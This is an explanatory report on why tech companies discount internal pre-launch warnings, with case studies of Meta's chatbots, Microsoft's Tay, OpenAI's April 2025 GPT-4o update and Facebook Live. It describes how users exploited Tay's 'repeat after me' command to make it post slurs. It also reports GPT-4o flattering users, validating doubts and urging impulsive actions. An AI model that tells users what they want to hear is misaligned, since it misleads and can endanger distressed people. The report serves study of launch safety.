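# Why internal pre-launch warnings about product misuse get discounted at tech companies

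## What an internal warning is and how a launch is decided

An internal warning is a statement, made by staff or appointed advisers before a launch decision, that a product is likely to cause a specific harm. In January 2024, for example, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbot characters under 18 for adults. Meta released its companion chatbots early that year, and in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among them, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing alleges* (2026).

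Employees at other technology companies have made similar predictions, and the companies still launched the products. In some cases the company discounted the warning, meaning it gave the warning less weight than the evidence at the time supported. In others it had grounds to go ahead, since a warning can be vague, mistaken, or right about a harm that is small compared with the benefit. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how companies decide to launch a product.

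### From proposal to release

A product usually starts with a team of engineers, designers and a product manager, who chooses what the team builds and answers for the results. A launch can also be a change to an existing product. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of the company's 2016 engineering handbook, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change, and by that definition Google sometimes made up to 70 launches a week. A review process has to handle that volume. Google wanted its own to be both light and thorough, but admitted that these aims conflict and found that engineers sidestep any process they think too burdensome.

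The product side or executives usually set the launch date, though outside events can fix it. Google's Santa-tracking site had to be ready by Christmas, and a team may need a feature ready for a conference keynote. Meta also gives its product teams a reason to launch quickly by rating them partly on speed, as NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). An applied scientist who had three months to reduce the problems in a major product before it shipped summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

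Several teams may review a product before launch. Security staff search for flaws that an attacker could exploit, lawyers check for legal exposure, and policy staff compare the product with the company's rules and with what governments expect. Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules against abuse of a product. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports an estimate by their professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), that there are more than 100,000 of them worldwide. Companies organise them in very different ways.

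These checks make up the launch review. For harm to users, the usual tool is a product risk assessment, which TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design* describes step by step. Staff from product, engineering, research, legal, public policy and trust and safety work out how a design could invite harm. They judge each harm by its severity and likelihood, then plan how to reduce it. The most common abuses, such as spam, are seldom the most severe, so a warning about a severe harm is often about something rare. Some companies add red teaming, in which insiders or outside experts try to make the product fail or do harm. GitHub's *Adding Community & Safety checks to new features* describes a simpler version, in which engineers at GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, review their colleagues' new features for ways they could enable harassment, much as security engineers review them for flaws.

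According to TSPA, data protection laws in most countries require privacy reviews, but wider safety reviews are only now becoming compulsory. Meta has been required to conduct privacy reviews since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Companies that develop AI models run further checks, since nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which concerns a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, lists the steps the company takes before updating ChatGPT. Staff run automated tests on prepared questions, experienced employees try the model by hand, and the company evaluates its safety. The last step is a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

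The timing of launch reviews varies as much as their membership. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry group, recommends weighing risks and involving the trust and safety team while a product is still in development. Many firms are not set up to do so. In the least developed arrangement TSPA describes, nobody is officially accountable for safety, no formal risk review exists, and progress depends on personal relationships; in the most developed, executives sponsor the work. Even a large company with specialist teams may tell them about a product late, as Facebook reportedly did before launching its livestreaming feature, Facebook Live, in 2016. A team that learns of a product while its design can still change can ask for a safer default setting or a smaller feature, but in the last weeks before launch it can ask for little except a delay.

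### Advice and blocking authority

A reviewer with blocking authority can stop a launch until someone fixes the problem, while an adviser can only state a view before somebody else decides. Outsiders can easily miss the difference because both may sit in the same meeting and fill in the same form.

Google's launch coordination engineers acted as gatekeepers, signing off on launches they judged safe, by which the company meant reliable under load. Meta's risk assessors once had a similar role for harm to users, and had to approve product updates before they could go to billions of people. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta was automating most of that work. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire, usually receives an instant automated decision with a list of requirements, and verifies for itself that it has met them. People review a project only in some cases, such as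 when it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback. According to internal documents, up to 90 percent of assessments would be automated. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, and that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was considering automating youth risk assessments too.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) describes an advisory arrangement in unusual detail. A Safety Advisory Group examines test results for the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the release decision, and may do so without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision.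 The framework also requires models above a certain level of capability to have sufficient safeguards before release, but the chief executive makes the final judgement on whether the safeguards suffice. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

A test can also block a launch. In its 2025 account of ChatGPT updates, OpenAI explained that the safety evaluations that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. It had used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. An employee worried about deception might therefore have had a measurement to cite but no formal way to hold the release.

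Reviewers themselves disagree about whether they should have a veto. Many of those whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as supplying accurate analysis and thought product managers should make the trade-offs, since a product also has to be useful and affordable. This is reasonable, because a reviewer responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to consider what users lose when a good product is delayed. On the other side, Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2020 after more than three dozen interviews that engineers and product managers held the power at every company it examined. Experts told its reporters that people who assess risk need a part in the final decision. Ahlawat and colleagues found that formal procedures help somewhat by giving the ethics team more leverage in negotiation, though the scientist who had three months and no say worked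 at a company with well-defined procedures.

### Misuse, harmful behaviour and malfunction

Misuse occurs when people use a product to harm others or themselves, such as by broadcasting an assault on a livestreaming service. A product can also do harm through its own behaviour while people use it as intended. For example, a chatbot may encourage a distressed user's delusion. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos, groups or accounts a user sees, may steer a teenager towards material about self-harm. A malfunction is a simpler failure, such as a site going down or an app losing data.

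The documented internal warnings are of the first two kinds. Malfunction has its own specialists, and at Google those specialists, the launch coordination engineers, had the power to sign off on launches. The fields share some vocabulary, which can mislead. Google's launch checklist included a question about whether a user could abuse the service, but its remedy was to cap the number of requests, which protects the servers but not a person whom another user is harassing.

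OpenAI makes a related distinction for its most severe risks, between a malicious user who exploits a model and a misaligned model that causes the harm autonomously. Refusals and account bans can stop a malicious user, but a misaligned model calls for oversight of its own actions. Some products raise both problems. Meta's staff worried that adults would create underage characters, which is misuse, and that chatbots would hold sexual conversations with teenagers, which is the product's own behaviour.

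### Four ways a warning fails

Organisational researchers have long classified the causes of foreseeable disasters. Watkins and Bazerman, in a *Harvard Business Review* article summarised by West in *Best In Brief*, separate failures to recognise a threat from failures to prioritise it and failures to mobilise against it. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, distinguishes signals that people misread because they seem to fit the organisation's existing beliefs, signals that people notice but do not act on, and signals scattered so widely that nobody sees the whole. For warnings about products, the most useful question is where the warning stopped on its way to a decision.

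An internal warning may never be voiced. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study on generative AI, found that product managers often assumed a dedicated ethics or compliance unit was dealing with the issue. They relied on other teams to bring them problems and, if anyone did raise a concern, left the decision to managers higher up. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) found that many researchers inside companies thought product teams were responsible for judging the harm of the researchers' inventions. Each group can believe in good faith that another team is handling the problem.

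An employee may voice a warning that never reaches the person who decides. Many of the specialists in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but admitted they knew little about how product teams then made decisions. Specialists in that position cannot tell whether a manager considered their warning or never saw it.

Leaders may hear a warning and overrule it. Meta employees wrote in March 2024 that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" on the company's chatbots and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Twitter also launched paid verification badges, as part of Twitter Blue, over the objections of its trust and safety staff in 2022.

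A company may also accept a warning and not act on it, which may be what happened with Sinha's objection. Sinha had asked that adults not be able to use underage characters for romance, and a message from February 2024 relayed the same view from Zuckerberg. A year later, the Wall Street Journal still found sexualised underage characters.

The remedy depends on the step at which the warning failed. A confidential reporting line may help people who are afraid to speak, but it doesn't help when a chief executive has heard the argument and disagrees. Giving reviewers a veto doesn't help if nobody tells them about the product.

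### Questions to put to each case

Five questions make cases comparable:

- Did someone give the warning before the launch?
- Was it specific about the harm and about who would cause or suffer it?
- Who received it?
- What reason did the company give for going ahead?
- Did the predicted harm follow?

For Sinha's message, some of these questions have clearer answers than others. The message dates from January 2024 and the release from "early 2024", so the message probably came first, though Reuters gives no exact launch date. It was specific, and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, received it and agreed. Zuckerberg's part is known only second-hand, because the documents in the court filing include nothing he wrote. The stated reason comes from a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, which says he favoured "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and fewer restrictions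 than staff had proposed. That reason applies to the wider policy and not to underage characters, where he seems to have sided with his staff. The kind of character Sinha objected to did appear, but the Journal's finding does not establish whether it injured anyone. Meta's spokesman called the filing cherry-picked and argued that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg asking for limits.

### Kinds of evidence

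Each kind of source on these questions is biased in some way. A company writing a post-mortem, its own account of what went wrong and why, has full access to the facts but chooses which to publish. Press reconstructions rely on people willing to talk, often those who lost the argument, and reporters write them after the harm, when hindsight bias makes it look more foreseeable than it was. Leaked memos preserve what people wrote at the time, though the leaker selects them. Court records become public against the company's wishes, but lawyers pick the passages that help their side. Witnesses who testify have usually taken a position by then, and may have seen only their own part of the company. In interview studies, researchers can ask people at many firms the same questions, but they tend to recruit the staff who give warnings and not the managers who receive them. Experiments can isolate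 a cause, but the participants have no product to ship and no career at stake. Comparative studies of fields such as aviation or medicine show what review can do under other conditions, and those conditions may explain the result.

All of these sources record failures far more often than warnings that worked. When a reviewer persuades a team to drop a feature, no victim comes forward, no court orders the emails released, and reporters have little to reconstruct. Companies also find these successes hard to see. TSPA points out that measuring prevention means estimating what would have happened without it, and the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had trouble defending their budgets for that reason. Google's launch engineers ideally wanted a previous launch disaster to justify each question on their checklist, so a question about a danger that reviewers had always caught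 in time would have been harder to justify. Nobody publishes a count of all the warnings that staff give, so even a long list of ignored warnings cannot show how often companies ignore them.

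## What companies said afterwards about Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft and OpenAI have each withdrawn a chatbot release within days of launching it and then publicly explained what went wrong. Microsoft's Tay, from 2016, is the better-known case. No internal warning about it is publicly known, though commentators often treat it as an example of a company ignoring an obvious danger. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is much closer to a case of a discounted warning, because some of the company's own testers had doubts about the update before its release.

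### How users exploited Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay was a research experiment for 18- to 24-year-olds that imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American woman. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from its users.

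Exploring Possibility Space (2016), by a blogger with experience in software development, gives the most detailed timeline of what followed. Users of 4chan, a message board known for trolling, started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. on launch day and goaded it for hours with little effect. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user accidentally found an undocumented command that made Tay post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions were on 4chan. Anyone could now make Tay publish a slur and share a screenshot of it. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Within 16 hours of the release it had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended the account.

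The evidence that users taught Tay to be racist is thinner than most retellings suggest. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), for example, described a bot "quickly corrupted by Internet trolling". One blogger first assumed that phrases users inserted had fed into Tay's later conversation, but looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. IEEE Spectrum maintains that Tay did absorb some of the language and use it unprompted. Its example is that Tay, asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, called Hitler the inventor of atheism. The blogger thought this answer was the kind of garbled sentence that such software produces from any large body of text.

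The disagreement over whether Tay repeated offensive text on command or learned it from users affects how one judges the launch. A tester who knew about the repeat command could have found that problem in minutes. If Tay gradually absorbed its users' language, the risk was built into the whole design and was much harder to test for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to have this second problem in mind when he told Quartz in September 2016 that AI had to withstand attempts to "pollute the corpus", meaning the text it learns from.

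### What Microsoft had tested, and whether anyone objected

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. He wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. The blogger found a rule governing what Tay would say about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. This supports at least the claim about filtering and shows that Microsoft did take some precautions, contrary to the story that it took none.

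But Lee said the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Someone testing for that will mostly check whether a willing user enjoys the conversation, and has less reason to try to make the bot praise Hitler. Lee said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He gave no examples of the abuse it had prepared for.

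Microsoft had already released a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts. Some 40 million people were using XiaoIce by the time of Lee's apology. Users sent it an average of 60 messages a month, and many regarded it as a friend, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025). Lee wrote that the company wondered after this experience whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". XiaoIce's popularity was good evidence that people would enjoy talking to Tay, but it was a poor guide to how Tay would withstand American trolls. Chinese social media is heavily censored, and Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft "didn't face the same thing in China". Two years without a serious attack could easily have made the American launch look safer than it was.

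The closest thing to an insider's objection is an anonymous comment under the blogger's timeline. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research and to have left because of the project's direction. Even if that is true, the commenter objected that Tay was really a search engine and did not deserve to be called AI, and did not mention abuse. Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", and Nadella told Quartz that "on some level it was a shock". According to Fast Co.Design, Lili Cheng, who directed the laboratory that developed Tay, woke up to discover that it had gone rogue.

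All three worked for Microsoft, and a company would usually rather admit to missing a danger than to overruling an employee who saw it. Somebody may also have predicted the attack and never spoken about it publicly. But on the current record, the attack was unforeseen, and Tay does not count as a case of managers dismissing a warning.

Outsiders found Microsoft's surprise hard to excuse. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* lists earlier bots that users had corrupted, among them Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose bot learned from its conversations and began to go wrong after it became popular on Reddit. The blogger found a command similar to Tay's repeat command in the code of ALICE, a much older chatbot. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued that any design team that didn't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. These criticisms establish that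 someone at Microsoft should have thought of the attack, but a danger that is obvious to people who have suffered online abuse may not occur to anyone on a team trying to make a bot entertaining.

Microsoft's later measures fit that reading, since they aimed to notice dangers earlier. In the Quartz interview, Nadella wondered whether a company should first release a bot in a more limited setting "and watch". Tay's successor, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion, and left the conversation if a user persisted. ITPro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reports a later interview in which Nadella said the company needed to be able to "foresee these attacks". Microsoft also set up an Office of Responsible AI, whose head had been in charge since July 2019, more than three years after Tay. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory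 of Tay?* describes the internal policies her team was writing as safeguards against a repeat.

### What each stage of OpenAI's review found

OpenAI had a much more elaborate review process by April 2025, and its post-mortem of 2 May gives the result of almost every stage. The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a new source of scores, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main source of scores, which had been limiting sycophancy.

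The updated GPT-4o tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Some of its replies were merely silly, as when a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in distress.

The GPT-4o update generally did well on automated tests with prepared questions, including tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. This was strange, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch review. A competitor, Anthropic, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022,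 as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). The safety evaluations were of little help because they mostly concerned malicious users, and a flattering chatbot can do harm even when no user is malicious.

The A/B test also went well. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tried these on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

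The hands-on check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", was the exception. Its testers know the Model Spec well, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off. Their article describes a chatbot that tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts can both be accurate. Staff may have discussed sycophancy by name on Slack while the formal test results contained only a remark about tone, and OpenAI conceded that it had had "discussions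 about risks related to sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while". But the accounts lead to different judgements of the launch, because a complaint that the model flatters people is a much more specific warning than a remark about tone.

The accounts also differ on the order of testing. OpenAI's general description of the process lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, whereas the Times article places the Model Behavior check after HH had won. If the article has the order right, the testers objected late in the process to a version that already had the best numbers.

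OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

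### Measured results against expert judgement

The decision was easier to defend on 24 April than it looks now. The testers could not say how many people the model would harm, or perhaps even what was wrong with it, and the A/B test recorded the reactions of the product's intended users. If a few employees could stop any release because it felt wrong, they would needlessly delay many good ones.

Even so, OpenAI gave the numbers too much weight. The company describes the hands-on check as a way to catch issues that automated tests or A/B tests "might miss". Setting the check aside because those tests looked good defeats its purpose, since it is most useful when the numbers are reassuring. OpenAI later wrote that it needed to be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing.

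The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault. Thumbs-up ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in A/B tests, and they had also helped to train the model. A model trained to win approval tends to get high ratings whether or not its answers deserve them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes 2023 research by Anthropic that found the same weakness in preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would like better. These models often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one that contradicted the user. The rate at which people return has a similar limitation, because someone may come back daily to a useful chatbot or to a flattering one.

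This was a mild case of discounting if OpenAI's account is right. The testers' warning was vague, but the evidence against it was weaker than it seemed, and the company could have paused to write a test for whatever was bothering them. The employees' account makes the case more serious, because it says the team had identified the problem and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

Even warnings backed by data can be discounted, as another episode at OpenAI shows. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product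 team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Three employees recalled that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not take up the suggestion until months later, after reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

The sceptics had a point about the evidence, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But a reminder to take a break takes little work to build and is easy to remove, so it hardly needs as much proof as withdrawing a product would. OpenAI had not delayed the April update over a feeling unsupported by figures, but this time even a study with figures was not enough to get a reminder added. Delaying the update and adding the reminder would both probably have reduced how much people used ChatGPT, which may partly explain the decisions, although neither OpenAI nor its employees have said so.

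### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important commitment was to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. In effect it promised that the testers' doubts of April 2025 could stop a future release. It also undertook to:

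- add sycophancy tests to the launch review;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its general release;
- announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations.

When it made this promise, OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly they must object, or who decides whether an objection is serious enough. Whoever approves launches could still consider a doubt and proceed.

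In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. But OpenAI could have made these improvements without changing who can stop a launch, so they do not show whether it kept its word. The clearest proof would be an update that scored well but that OpenAI held back because experienced staff disliked it. Outsiders would probably learn of such a case only if the company or an employee disclosed it, though the release rules OpenAI adopted in 2026 put more of its requirements in writing.

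Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A tester who objected to an engaging but flattering model that autumn would have been arguing against this target.

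### What a post-mortem leaves out

A post-mortem is most believable where it makes the company that wrote it look bad. Outsiders could see that the update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, but they could not have known that testers had sensed something wrong and OpenAI had launched it anyway. OpenAI gained little by disclosing this, which is a good reason to believe it. Microsoft's statement that nobody foresaw the attack on Tay deserves more caution, because saying that someone had foreseen it would have been more embarrassing.

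Both companies also wrote quickly. Lee published his apology two days after Tay's launch, while engineers were still working on the vulnerability, and never mentioned the repeat command. He may have wanted to avoid advertising a flaw before his team had fixed it, but the omission would lead readers to picture an ingenious attack by outsiders. The blogger suspected that the command was left over from early development and that ordinary quality checks should have removed it, but admitted to having no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's procedures. If the guess is right, at least one developer at Microsoft knew the command existed, and that knowledge didn't reach whoever was thinking about abuse.

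OpenAI's omissions are easier to identify, because reporters later interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees. The company wrote that it had restored a version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, known internally as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI chose it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, but the company's fullest explanation left this out. The post also mentions usage patterns only as something A/B tests generally measure. It does not disclose that HH had made people more likely to return each day, which gave the company a commercial reason to prefer it.

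OpenAI's post-mortem also makes the danger seem newer than it was. It said that many users now brought intimate problems to ChatGPT, and that this had been less common a year earlier. But in March 2025 Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. Staff had argued about emotional dependence as early as 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".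 She said this after the harm had become public, but employees had debated the issue in memos and Slack messages well before then.

These earlier concerns were about emotional dependence in general, so they don't count as warnings about the April update. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update alone can't account for the worst of these reported harms, because HH was available for only a few days and other sycophantic versions were available for much longer.

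Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI said who approved its launch. OpenAI's post uses "we" both for whoever decided to launch and for the company that later regretted it. A reader cannot tell whether whoever decided spoke to the testers, read a summary of their comments or saw only that most of the results were good.

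## What reporting and leaked files show about livestreamed violence

Reporters have traced the hurried launch of Facebook Live to a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and found some evidence that safety staff asked for a delay. Leaked documents describe the controls the service still lacked in March 2019, when a gunman used it to broadcast a massacre. Similar material about a rival service, TikTok LIVE, became public through a lawsuit by the state of Utah.

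### Two months from decision to launch

Early in 2016, near the end of a product meeting, Zuckerberg made a snap decision to offer live video to more than a billion Facebook users. The Wall Street Journal investigated the launch a year later, and the Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn't Ready for Its Dark Side* summarises its findings. One Thursday, Facebook took more than 100 employees off their other projects and put them into what it calls a "lockdown". They worked around the clock for two months, and the service launched worldwide in April. According to Cynopsis, a media trade publication, the Journal attributed the hurry to Facebook's loss of younger users to live video products like Snapchat.

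iPhone users had been able to broadcast on Facebook Live since January, according to Romm's *Facebook Live Atrocities* (2023), and the April launch extended the feature to other devices. Facebook could have treated those early months as a limited trial, as Microsoft's chief executive later suggested for chatbots, but it spent most of them rushing to expand.

Type Investigations reported that Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, learned of the launch "a couple months" beforehand, and treated this as late notice. But if the whole push took only two months, Stamos may have heard about it near the start of the lockdown. That would have been too late to influence Zuckerberg's decision, but perhaps no later than many of the engineers found out. The policy and trust and safety teams also learned of it relatively late, though the article gives no date.

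One unnamed source told Type Investigations that these teams recommended a delay and that the company ignored them. A Facebook spokesperson denied that the rollout was hasty and said the company had thought about both the good uses of Live and "the types of bad things that can happen". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can list a product's likely abuses and still leave too little time to prepare for them.

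A different unnamed source told the Journal that Facebook "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium" during planning, according to CBS News' *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma*. That sounds more like Facebook failed to see the danger than like someone overruled a warning about it. Both may have happened, in different parts of the company. The product's planners could have missed the danger because the staff who dealt with abuse every day were not yet involved.

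Late consultation weakens a warning. By the time the safety teams heard about Live, it was the chief executive's top priority and more than 100 people were working on it, so any request for more time meant holding up a large, high-priority project. The teams also had little time to gather evidence. Stamos said his staff normally compared dangers on a grid showing how common each was, how likely it was and how much damage it could do. Without time for this analysis, a team can say that a launch feels premature but will struggle to say which control would make it acceptable. Stamos thought earlier involvement might have helped his team prevent some of the problems.

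### The first year of broadcasts

In June 2016, two months after the launch, a supporter of the Islamic State murdered a police officer and the officer's partner near Paris, then urged others to kill in a 12-minute Facebook Live broadcast. Romm also lists a suicide in Turkey that October and the half-hour beating of a disabled 18-year-old in Chicago in January 2017. In July 2016, Philando Castile's girlfriend used Live to show the immediate aftermath of his shooting by a Minnesota police officer. But that video, one of the best-known early broadcasts, had obvious public value, and a rule that removed all violent footage would have suppressed it too.

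The Journal counted at least 50 acts of violence on Facebook Live by March 2017. BuzzFeed News later counted at least 45 since December 2015, or about two a month (Reisinger, *Facebook Live Has Been Used to Stream Nearly 50 Acts of Violence*, 2017). Both counts are minimums because such a large service is hard to search. They are also very small compared with the number of broadcasts, which had reached millions a day by 2019. At a launch review in early 2016, a product manager who said violence would be extremely rare and a trust and safety specialist who said it would be horrific would both have been right.

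Two sources told Type Investigations that the Live team worked around the clock after the launch to remove videos of suicides, rapes and other violence. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, confirmed part of this account on the record in 2018, saying that after "a string of bad things" the company realised it had to move faster. Staff dropped other priorities and went into another lockdown, this time to fix the service. It lasted two to three months, at least as long as the original rush.

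In March 2017 Facebook added tools for reporting a suicidal broadcaster. In April a man in Cleveland uploaded a video of himself killing a stranger and then confessed on Live. Zuckerberg announced in May that Facebook would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 already checking reports of inappropriate content. BuzzFeed counted nine violent streams in April and three in May, but these numbers are too small to show a trend. Reisinger suggested that the extra staff might already be making a difference, which seems unlikely so soon after the announcement.

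### The Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the company's account a few days later, Rosen wrote that the live video had fewer than 200 views, that no user reported it during the broadcast, and that the first report arrived 29 minutes after it began, or 12 minutes after it ended. Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, disputed this and said he had reported the stream during the attack, according to Business Insider.

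Good Morning America reported that New Zealand police told ABC News they contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., 48 minutes after the first emergency call. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from them. By then it had about 4,000 views, and at least one viewer had copied it. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through.

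Facebook prioritised user reports about videos that were still live. After the suicides of 2016 and 2017, it extended this priority to broadcasts that had just ended, but only if the user reported a suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video gave a different reason, so the report went through a different procedure and did not get urgent attention.

Facebook's detection software also missed the attack. Rosen said that such software learns from thousands of examples, and that footage like this was rare. He added that a less selective system might flag thousands of harmless video-game streams, making a real attack harder to find.

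A 22-page internal document from June 2019 gives details that Rosen's account left out. Former employee Frances Haugen copied it along with many other Facebook files, and Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes it. Before the attack, Facebook's systems could detect a violation only after five minutes of broadcast. Engineers then trained the software on police body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational and simulated shootings, which cut the time needed to flag a livestreamed shooting to about 12 seconds. The improved systems later failed to flag the killing of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and a bomb threat that an extremist broadcast for hours.

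The document also states that users could lose access to Live only by breaking a rule while broadcasting, and that an account staff had flagged as a potential terrorist "wouldn't be limited". Facebook's public description was somewhat different. In *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (2019), Rosen wrote that people who repeatedly broke rules anywhere on Facebook could temporarily lose access to the whole site, including Live. The two descriptions are compatible if the internal document refers only to bans specific to Live. Under either version, someone caught once sharing terrorist material could usually keep broadcasting.

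Facebook introduced a "one strike" rule for Live in May 2019. Anyone who broke its most serious policies, on Live or elsewhere, would now lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days, after a first offence. Rosen gave the example of someone who shared a link to a terrorist group's statement without context.

### Which controls could have existed at launch

Facebook introduced most of its safeguards one to three years after the launch, and added another in June 2024, five years after Christchurch. Since then, an account has had to be at least 60 days old before its owner can broadcast, and a Page or professional profile has also needed at least 100 followers. Meta's *Live Video API*, a page for software developers, still listed these requirements in July 2026. Several of the later measures seem to have been feasible in April 2016, because they needed a decision or some design work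 but not new technology.

| Measure | Introduced | Feasible in April 2016? |
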